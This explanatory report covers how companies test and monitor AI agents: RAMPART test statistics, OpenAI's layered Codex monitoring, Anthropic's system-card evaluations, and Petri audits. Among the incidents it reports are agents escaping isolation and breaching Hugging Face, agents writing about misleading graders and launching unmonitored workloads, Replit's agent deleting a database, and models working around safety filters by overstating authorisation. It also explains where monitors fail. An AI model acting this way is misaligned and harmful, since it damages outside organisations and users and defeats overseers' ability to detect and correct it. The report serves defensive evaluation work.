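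The test also needs a companion in which the user does give permission and the agent has to make the repair.

RAMPART was not designed mainly for mistakes like this one, which happened without anyone attacking Replit's agent. Microsoft says RAMPART's most mature coverage is of indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft's *Overview* lists that as the only type of attack supplied. RAMPART has a label for actions that go beyond an agent's authority, but the label only groups results in the report, so the team has to write the scenario.

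The closest ready-made format is the behavioural probe, which checks whether the agent does what it should, without attacking it. Microsoft's *Behavioral Probe* describes a test that examines each turn and stops as soon as it detects the expected behaviour, which it counts as safe. This works when the agent must do something, such as search for a report, but not when it must avoid doing something. If the expected behaviour is "has not changed the database", the agent's first harmless reply would meet that condition, so the test would stop and pass before the agent had a chance to delete anything.

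An adapter that receives only the agent's text causes a similar error. The check for a tool call then always returns "not detected", according to Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*. A tester who inverted that check to confirm that the agent had not called a tool would get a pass every time. Microsoft warns that an empty list of tool calls means "no observations", not that nothing happened. A safer test for the Replit scenario would let the whole conversation finish, compare the databases in its own code and record the result manually, which RAMPART allows.

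RAMPART also includes an LLM judge, which could help check the agent's explanation. Microsoft's *API Reference — Evaluators* shows that the judge's default instructions are to answer "not detected" when the evidence is ambiguous. A judge used to detect false statements will therefore pass doubtful cases, so a person should read some of them.

One scenario is a narrow test, so the team should also vary it. The instruction could appear in the chat instead of a file, or the query could return an error instead of no results. Microsoft's incident responders generated 100 variants of a reported vulnerability, applied fixes and reran the variants to see whether the fixes worked, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, says RAMPART reduced weeks of work to hours, but he doesn't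 say how many variants succeeded before or after the fixes.

### Eight safe runs out of ten

Because an agent may behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a threshold. Microsoft's announcement gives the example of an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. With ten runs, at least eight must be safe. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would pass with probability

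P(8, 9 or 10 safe) = 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

so it would get through more than a third of the time. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

| True share of safe runs | Chance of at least 8 safe in 10 | Chance of 10 safe in 10 | Chance of 100 safe in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 70% | 38% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 93% | 35% | Almost zero |
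| 95% | 99% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

More runs help even if the threshold stays at 80%. If at least 80 of 100 runs had to be safe, the 70% agent would pass only about 2% of the time. But the threshold also has to suit the harm. A company might accept an agent that forgets to cite a source in one run out of ten, but it could hardly accept one that deletes a database that often. Either agent would pass the first rule 93% of the time.

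The software applies a stricter rule than the one in the announcement. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* describes the 80% threshold but also states that any unsafe run makes the whole group fail. The source code in Microsoft's *API Reference — pytest Plugin* confirms this, at least in the June 2026 version. The threshold therefore matters only for runs that end without a verdict, for instance because of a technical error. Under this rule, the 70% agent would pass about 3% of the time, not 38%.

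A release gate may be even stricter. According to Microsoft's *CI Integration*, each run counts as a separate pytest test, and RAMPART leaves pytest's overall pass or fail signal unchanged. In the example code, a run that ends in an error would fail its test. If the gate relies on that overall signal, one network fault could block a release even though the other nine of the ten runs were safe and the threshold was 80%. A team would want to rerun the test after such a fault.

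Reruns can let an unsafe agent pass the gate if the team also uses them after unsafe results. An agent that is safe in 95% of runs has a 60% chance of ten safe runs in a row. If the team allows three attempts at those ten runs, the agent's chance of passing at least once rises to about 94%. The team should therefore count every unsafe result, even if a later attempt succeeds.

### A thousand runs without a failure

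Like the small test sets in the opening section, even a large number of safe runs leaves room for rare failures. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Denying the agent access to the production database is a much easier way to prevent this particular failure.

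The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a team writes ten scenarios and runs each one 100 times. It has 1,000 results, but if the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the team has made only ten observations. Even if the team had picked them at random from real use, finding no failures would be consistent with the agent failing in up to 26% of all scenarios. New scenarios would be more informative than further repeats.

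The tests also have to resemble real use, because even many short conversations in a new project are weak evidence of how an agent will behave after days of work in a messy one. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours over nine days when it deleted the database. By then the project contained old instructions, half-finished repairs and invented data. RAMPART starts each run with a new session, and a behavioural probe allows 25 exchanges by default.

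A company can test that situation by saving the environment late in a long project and starting many runs from it. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) introduces two open-source tools from Columbia University that copy and restore an agent's whole computing environment, not just its database. With such tools, Replit could have saved a project on its ninth day and given the agent the same risky task 100 times. The results would apply only to that project at that moment, so Replit would need to save several projects to learn how the agent behaves for customers in general.

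### Isolating the test environment

When a test gives an agent a reason to delete a database, the agent will sometimes do it, so the test must use a disposable copy. Even routine tests can be dangerous without one. According to The Register, Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

Isolation also keeps one run from distorting the results of the next. If the agent deletes the test database in the third run and nobody restores it, there is nothing left to delete in the fourth. Comparing the database before and after the fourth run would show no change, so the run would be counted as safe. A new RAMPART session gives the agent a new conversation, but the team's own code must restore the database.

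A copy of the app may still be able to reach outside systems, for example by using stored passwords to log in to live services or by sending email. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of real organisations. The team should therefore replace every real password with a dummy one and block network access except to the services the test needs. It should set these controls outside the agent's environment, where the agent cannot change them.

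The team should test the isolation before it tests the agent. It can run an ordinary script inside the environment that tries to open an outside website, look up an outside address and write to the production database. If any of these attempts succeeds, the agent could do the same.

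## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Tests in a disposable copy show how an agent handles the situations its testers thought of. Once people start using the agent, the company can also monitor it, usually by having another model read the agent's work and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI does this when its own staff use its coding agent, Codex, so it is both the developer and the deployer. In reports from July to October 2026, OpenAI explained how the monitoring works and why it did not stop a serious incident that summer.

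### What earlier tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. While a limited number of staff were using it, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. As in Microsoft's tests of agents, some were visible only across a whole session, because each step looked acceptable on its own. The model also often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

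OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who may let the agent continue after a false alarm. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. It gave no counts, and the model did not always attempt the same action in the replay, so the improvement is hard to measure.

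One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. Companies that rate severity only by the damage done would treat such a near miss as minor, so they should also consider what the agent attempted.

Live monitoring covers a wider range of tasks than fixed tests, and the tasks are real. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can overstate a risk as well as understate it. (The discussion of Claude Opus 5.5 covers how models behave when they recognise a test.)

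### Four layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a four-layer system. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases. The table combines the details in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*.

| Layer | What it does | Use on staff's Codex sessions |
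|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | None; these sessions go straight to layer 1 |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | A model reads the recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | At the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space |
| 2. Investigative agent | An agent reads the full history, reconstructs events and can run code in isolation to check evidence | When the reviewer flags something |
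| 3. Automated investigation | Software compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person | For sensitive work |

The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. In its August technical report on the summer's incident, OpenAI also lists data theft, sabotage and destructive behaviour. The second layer has two kinds of investigator. One looks for security incidents that may need someone to step in, and the other for behaviour that is worth studying but may not be urgent.

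According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

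By October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was monitoring all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning (trial and reward) training run, evaluation and use of tools by models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that only top-severity alerts page the security team immediately, and that OpenAI had found unmonitored workloads launched by its own agents. A company that claims full coverage should therefore compare its list of monitored runs with a separate record of everything that ran.

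### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on coding agents and certain training runs, and that monitoring was not active in these evaluations.

Ordinary security tools raised alarms. On 27 June, one detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A second alert on 5 July led responders to a compromised internal server, which they took offline. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. They breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July.

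Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication with one another. Better detection alone would not have fixed this problem. The rule introduced afterwards addresses the decision of 27 June more directly, because staff who are unsure must now pause the activity instead of letting it continue.

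OpenAI also extended monitoring to research work and set up round-the-clock paging. It is writing rules on what response each behaviour requires and who may stop a run, and building software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded incident with its current monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI points out that no independent check of this result has been published. In the technical report's timeline, the agents first contacted the internet about three days before the breach, so OpenAI appears to date the escape from a later event. Like xAI's retest of Grok, the replay is a regression test, so it is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident.

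A real incident in September is better evidence, although it is only one case. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Why most alerts can be false

False alarms can outnumber real faults when faults are rare, as in the shop's attack scan, and misaligned runs may be much rarer than successful attacks. Suppose 100 of a company's one million agent runs are misaligned. Its monitor flags 90% of the misaligned runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

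| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, so the monitor's precision is 0.9%. The general formula is

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *s* is sensitivity, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of runs that are misaligned. Raising sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because it would add only ten real alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless runs.

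Published false-alarm rates are often much higher than 1%. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether three models could spot decisions by an agent that its user should know about. Each of its benchmarks had 50 samples with such a decision and 50 without. GLM-5.3 had the lowest false-alarm rate, 12%, using the paper's own method, and caught 76% of the decisions on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, 88%, working from the raw record.

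About 86% of GLM-5.3's alerts were correct at its best false-alarm rate, 12%, because half the samples contained something to find. If a monitor with the same error rates screened the million runs, it would produce 76 correct alerts and about 120,000 false ones, or roughly one correct alert in 1,600. The 12% rate is based on six false alarms in 50 harmless samples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, at 95% confidence. A buyer should therefore ask what a monitor's false-alarm rate is on ordinary work, and how many harmless runs the seller used to measure it.

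The false-alarm rate, like an attack success rate, depends on what the company counts. OpenAI reviews a Codex session at the end of every turn, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would give a harmless 20-turn session an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the checks were independent.

False alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that flags the calls in which an agent leaks information. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag if errors were independent, but the actual figure was 59%. Of the flagged calls, 24% were real leaks. A company that halts the agent at every flag would still interrupt most episodes, so it needs to set the threshold by episode instead of by call.

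Precision can be much higher when the fault is common. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that detects security problems in a company's own use of agents. Two automatic tiers selected sessions for human analysts, who judged 34% of the selected sessions to be real problems. Another 17% were correct detections of activity without malicious intent, mostly by the company's own security testers, and 49% were false alarms. Most of the real problems were exposed passwords and other credentials, which are fairly common. Many other kinds of attack are extremely rare, so the 34% does not show how well the system would detect them.

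### A second review and severity levels

A second review can remove many of the false alarms. If a more thorough model reviewed the 10,089 alerts with the same error rates as the first, it would keep 81 of the 90 real ones and about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining alerts would be real. That estimate is optimistic, because the harmless runs that the first monitor flagged are probably harder than average to classify. If the second model wrongly kept 10% of them, 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 7.5% of the alerts would be real.

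The second review also wrongly clears nine misaligned runs, so the two stages together catch 81% of them instead of 90%. This is a reason for the first stage to use a low threshold for flagging, as OpenAI's probes do, and for later stages to use more evidence. A second model that reads the same text with the same instructions will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Severity levels determine who sees the remaining alerts and how soon. An alert about a possible break-in can wake someone at night, while one about an agent exaggerating its test results can wait until morning. This keeps the urgent queue short enough for people to take it seriously. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) measures success by whether engineers keep paying attention to the alerts. It also recommends that each alert include a question that can be answered in one line, and that it go to someone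 with the power to reject the work or stop it. The danger is that the system rates a serious case too low and nobody reads the alert in time.

### Sampling the runs that nobody flagged

Severity levels and a second review cover only the runs the monitor flagged, so they can't show how many misaligned runs it missed. The company has to examine some unflagged runs to estimate that number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends having people review flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses.

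The sample must be random for reviewers to estimate the total number of missed cases from the ones they find. With a random 5% sample, each missed case they find represents about 20 in the whole set. They can't make this estimate if they pick sessions that look interesting.

This estimate is imprecise when faults are rare. In the example, the monitor missed ten runs. A 5% sample would contain nearly 50,000 of the unflagged runs, but would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of those ten. A company that found no misses could conclude with 95% confidence only that there were no more than about 58 in total. The monitor's sensitivity could then be as low as 61%, though it is actually 90%. With a 20% sample that also contained no misses, the limit would fall to about 13. The company could review fewer runs by sampling more heavily where a miss would do most harm, such as sessions with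 access to live customer data, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Few companies could have people read 50,000 runs, so a model usually has to read them, and the estimate then omits anything the model fails to detect. OpenAI sends its layer 1 reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. This measures what the probes miss, but only the cases that the reviewer catches.

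The sample also excludes staff's Codex sessions, because they skip the probes and all go straight to the reviewer. Estimating how much the reviewer misses would require a closer look at sessions it had cleared. OpenAI's listed checks on the system include audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming and tests on simulated attacks. The audits could provide this estimate if they include a random selection of cleared sessions.

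### Written reasoning as evidence

OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. For example, when the online shop's assistant refunds the wrong order, the payment record looks the same whether the model misread a number or had identified the refund as improper and issued it anyway. The reasoning may show which happened. In the July incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, the models wrote openly about trying to mislead the automatic graders.

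Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training could make models' written reasoning less informative. OpenAI studied models older than GPT-6 Astra and found that they struggled to control their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, though longer reasoning and further training reduced it. The result was reassuring for those models, but it may not hold for newer ones.

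Training can also accidentally teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, if graders reward or penalise the model for what it writes there. OpenAI discovered that graders had been able to see the reasoning in some of its training runs, but concluded that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees and notes that Anthropic made the same mistake with several models.

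A reviewer has a strong reason to investigate when an agent's reasoning describes a forbidden plan, but a weaker reason to close a case when the reasoning seems harmless, especially if the tool calls look wrong.

A monitoring model may also misinterpret what it reads. Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who examined the July incident, found that AI-written analyses of it were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Fortune's conclusion that monitoring written reasoning may not be a particularly effective defence goes somewhat further than this evidence, because flagging a session for attention is easier than correctly explaining a complicated attack. But the criticism does apply to OpenAI's second layer, which reconstructs events for the people who decide how to respond. They should be able to open the underlying record instead of relying on the summary.

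### The delay between an action and its review

OpenAI checks Codex's work at the end of each turn, so it can detect harmful actions only after they happen. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding a problem, and responders then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if OpenAI meets all three targets, an agent could continue for about 90 minutes after a harmful action before anyone pauses it.

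That would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed many hours to get from their first escape to the breach, but too late for Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent could delete with a single command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the general rule that a check after an irreversible action can only document it. These actions need a control that operates beforehand, such as a read-only account or human approval.

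OpenAI also offers a check of this kind, called auto-review, in Codex. Before the agent runs a tool call that needs extra permissions, a second model examines it. If the call is risky, the model either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident. Because auto-review delays the agent, it is better suited to checking a few risky actions than every file the agent reads.

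### Employees' privacy

Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the person using it. A coding session contains the employee's questions, mistakes and pasted text, which may include private messages or a colleague's personal details. Random sampling increases the privacy concern because reviewers will read sessions from people whose agents did nothing suspicious.

Better monitoring can require more personal data. Many of the harmless detections in *ADR* came from security staff doing their jobs, and *ADR* suggests that the system consider who the user is and what they intend. That would reduce pointless alerts but require a profile of each employee. A list of approved security tests might prevent many of the same alerts with less data.

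A company can limit the intrusion by telling staff what it records, using software to screen the records first, and hiding names until a reviewer needs them. It should also restrict access to the records and delete them after a fixed period, especially since they may contain passwords. It should state in writing that managers may not use the transcripts to judge performance, because employees might otherwise move their work to unmonitored tools. Employment and data-protection laws differ between countries and may require more.

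### What an ordinary deployer can monitor

Most deployers have less information about their models than OpenAI has. Developers often give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and a company that uses a model through a cloud service cannot probe its internal activity. The company can still record every message, tool call and result, and make the same checks as in the Replit test, but these records and checks are weaker evidence of why an agent acted as it did.

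The online shop is also short of people. OpenAI can page three teams at any hour, while the shop may have one engineer and nobody on call at night. But the shop has fewer conversations to monitor. With 10,000 conversations a month and a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation, it would get about 100 false alarms a month. At ten minutes each, they would take around 17 hours to review. At the 12% rate measured for GLM-5.3, reviewing them would take 200 hours a month, more than a full-time job.

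The shop could keep the load manageable by monitoring only the conversations in which the assistant issued a refund or opened a customer's records, and a small random sample of the rest. An alert at midnight would still wait until morning, so the payment software should also stop refunds once the night's total passes a fixed amount.

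## Claude Opus 5.5: what a developer tests before release

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran beforehand. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, behaviour as an agent and alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its developer and users want. A company that builds on the model also takes on its weaknesses, so the card is a good source of ideas for the company's own tests.

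### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Capability tests measure what the model could do for someone trying to cause harm. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the CB-1 level could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the CB-2 level could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1.

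A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. In a simulated covert influence campaign, this variant of Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 but slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Ordinary customers can't repeat this test because they don't have the variant.

In Anthropic's safeguard tests, Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave harmful answers to single requests slightly more often than Opus 5, mainly about illegal substances. Anthropic also tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

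Anthropic also deploys its own models, through the chat service claude.ai. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A company that connects its own software to the model writes its own system prompt, so it may not get the same improvement.

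### Alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic's most comprehensive one is an automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, the audit checked whether the model cooperated with misuse, misled users or took harmful actions on its own initiative. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model tested so far and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given.

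According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, the card also notes that Opus 5.5 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify. The trick in the opening section, where a customer of the online shop claims to be a store manager, exploits this weakness. A shop that uses Opus 5.5 should therefore test early how the model responds to such claims, despite its record score.

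Another evaluation tests models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. In most of the evaluation's more than 1,800 scenarios, the model can complete its task only by escaping, and the correct response is to stop and report that the task can't be done. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

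| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Opus 5.5's 3.3% is about 60 scenarios, compared with nearly 400 for Mythos 5.1. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to matter, because chance could move either figure by about 0.8 percentage points. These percentages don't show how often the models would escape during ordinary work, where few tasks require an escape and the sandbox should be stronger.

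Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of a model for misaligned behaviour. For Mythos 5.1, monitoring found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and other permission problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, or 100 in a million, not counting any the monitor missed. In the detected cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task and did not appear to have an aim of its own.

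### The overall rating

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the earlier rating was for Fable 5, its most capable public model, and that Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Anthropic raised the rating in August because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

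Opus 5.5 then achieved the best audit scores so far, but the rating stayed at low. The rating therefore depends on how much Anthropic trusts its evidence as well as on the scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment already found should do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument also relies on safeguards to stop some of the harm if these claims are wrong.

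The rating covers only catastrophes. Opus 5.5 could issue thousands of improper refunds without affecting the rating, so a deployer can't use it to predict how often the model will make mistakes.

Outside testing of Opus 5.5 did not fully check the alignment results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access for ten business days and examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not assess alignment. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The consultancy Frontier Design also tested the model before release.

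### The models released in November

Anthropic released two newer models on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). As before, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's judgement about the model's effect on AI research (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the misalignment rating is still low.

Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of both versions of the new model than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, which lowers the confidence the test results deserve.

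The release also complicates testing for some deployers. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2's filters block, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A biotechnology company testing Fable 5.2 may therefore be unknowingly scoring answers from two models, so it should record which model produced each answer.

### How Petri runs an audit

Companies can run a similar audit with Petri, open-source software that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the first tests, which used 111 sets of scenario instructions to examine 14 models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs now develops the software with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

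An audit starts from a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds, and users can write their own. A seed for the shop might read: "A customer wants a $400 refund and claims the manager has approved it. Find out whether the assistant pays without checking."

A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation. It can write a system prompt for the model under test, called the target, and invent tools for it, such as a refund function. The auditor then plays the customer and sends the opening message.

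The target replies or calls a tool. If it calls the refund function, the auditor makes up the result, perhaps a message that the payment went through, so no money moves. The auditor reads what the target did and chooses its next message. Anthropic also lets the auditor return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. If the target refuses to pay because the customer has no proof, the auditor could go back to the start and have the customer supply a fake approval number. By default, a conversation can last up to 30 turns.

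A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, such as flattering the user or doing something dangerous, and cites the messages that support each score. On most dimensions, a higher score is worse. One measures whether the target recognised the test as a test.

The auditor can go back after a refusal, so it resembles a persistent attacker more than a single customer. This makes its results closer to the per-goal success rates from scanners such as Promptfoo than to a per-message rate.

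### Running Petri on the refund assistant

The shop could put its real system prompt and tool descriptions into custom seeds. It could also add a judging dimension for its own rules, such as the $100 limit and the identity check. The model's role in the test would then be much closer to its real one.

If the system prompt includes the line "Trust our customers and avoid asking for proof," the shop could run the same seeds with and without it. If the assistant accepted fake approvals far more often with the line, the shop would have found a fault that Anthropic could not, because Anthropic never saw the line. The shop should repeat each seed several times, since the auditor will write a different conversation each time. Meridian Labs recommends a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for measuring how often one behaviour occurs, because it generates many tests for the same behaviour.

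A low average score for bad behaviour would be encouraging, but it can hide serious cases. If 97 transcripts score 1 and three score 9, the average is only 1.24, so the shop should read the three that scored 9.

Even if the transcripts showed no problems, much of the deployed system would remain untested. When the auditor makes up the tool results, the payment software never runs, so the audit cannot test whether that software enforces the $100 limit. The search component and the filters also go untested unless the shop connects them to the test. An auditor that knows little about the shop may also invent an order history without the partial refunds, duplicate accounts and failed deliveries found in real ones.

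The judge can miss faults too, like the LLM judges discussed under Air Canada's chatbot. If the auditor, target and judge are all versions of the same model, they may make the same mistakes. For example, if they all accept a manager's claim, the auditor may not test it and the judge will not mark the refund as a fault. Using models from different developers for the three roles should help.

### When a model recognises a test

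Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test scenarios and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it takes to be real. The tests will show a fault rate of

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%

If the model believed every customer in live use was real, the rate would be 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

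Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's Risk Report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Altering a model's internal activity can provide stronger evidence of whether it behaves better when it recognises a test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used this method to suppress the model's recognition of tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that some misaligned behaviour then became modestly more common. This suggests that recognising tests had been making the model behave better, and that ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable. But changing a model's internal activity may also disturb it in other ways, so the experiment doesn't give an exact correction for other test scores.

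The models' voiced suspicion that they were being tested is unlikely to account for most of the improvement in the sandbox test. Mythos 5.2 escaped far less often than Mythos 5.1 and voiced more suspicion, but Opus 5.5 escaped at almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2 while voicing less. Unvoiced suspicion might account for the improvement, especially since a task that can be completed only by escaping is unusual in ordinary work.

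A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic studied the incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it showed recklessness, meaning it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

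Signs of a test can therefore be dangerous in a live system. If the shop's real database still contains customers called "Test User", or a tool returns the word "dummy", the assistant might treat a refund as having no consequences. A model that detects a test does not always behave better, however. Tests can also overstate a risk, as with the OpenAI models that heeded warnings more often in real use than in tests.

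### Tests built from real traffic

A test based on real conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than one that uses invented customers, who often explain the problem clearly, supply every relevant fact and lead straight to a moral choice. Real customers make typing errors, change the subject and send photos of the wrong receipt.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that resembled its production traffic, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, and separately tested whether the model avoided deleting data and asked for confirmation. A deployer's tests can match its own customers' behaviour even more closely, because it has records of their conversations.

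The shop could take 200 conversations in which a customer asked for a refund, stop each one just before the assistant made its decision, and have the new model continue. It would need to remove personal details first. It should replace them with realistic invented names, addresses and order numbers that match across the conversation and the dummy database, because a placeholder like "[REDACTED]" would show the model that it is being tested.

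The method works best for testing a single decision. Once the new model replies differently from the old one, the customer's recorded next message may no longer make sense, and a simulated customer has to take over. The old model also wrote the earlier replies in the transcript, and the new model may imitate their style or treat it as unusual. 200 ordinary conversations may not include anyone pretending to be a manager, so the shop would still need to add hostile requests. It could insert each one into a real conversation after the customer has asked about a delivery.

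The shop can check whether the realistic tests are any better by comparing their results with live monitoring. If the assistant wrongly grants 1% of late refunds in tests and 4% in real use, the tests understate the error rate. Evaluation awareness is one possible cause, but customers may also have found a trick that the testers missed.

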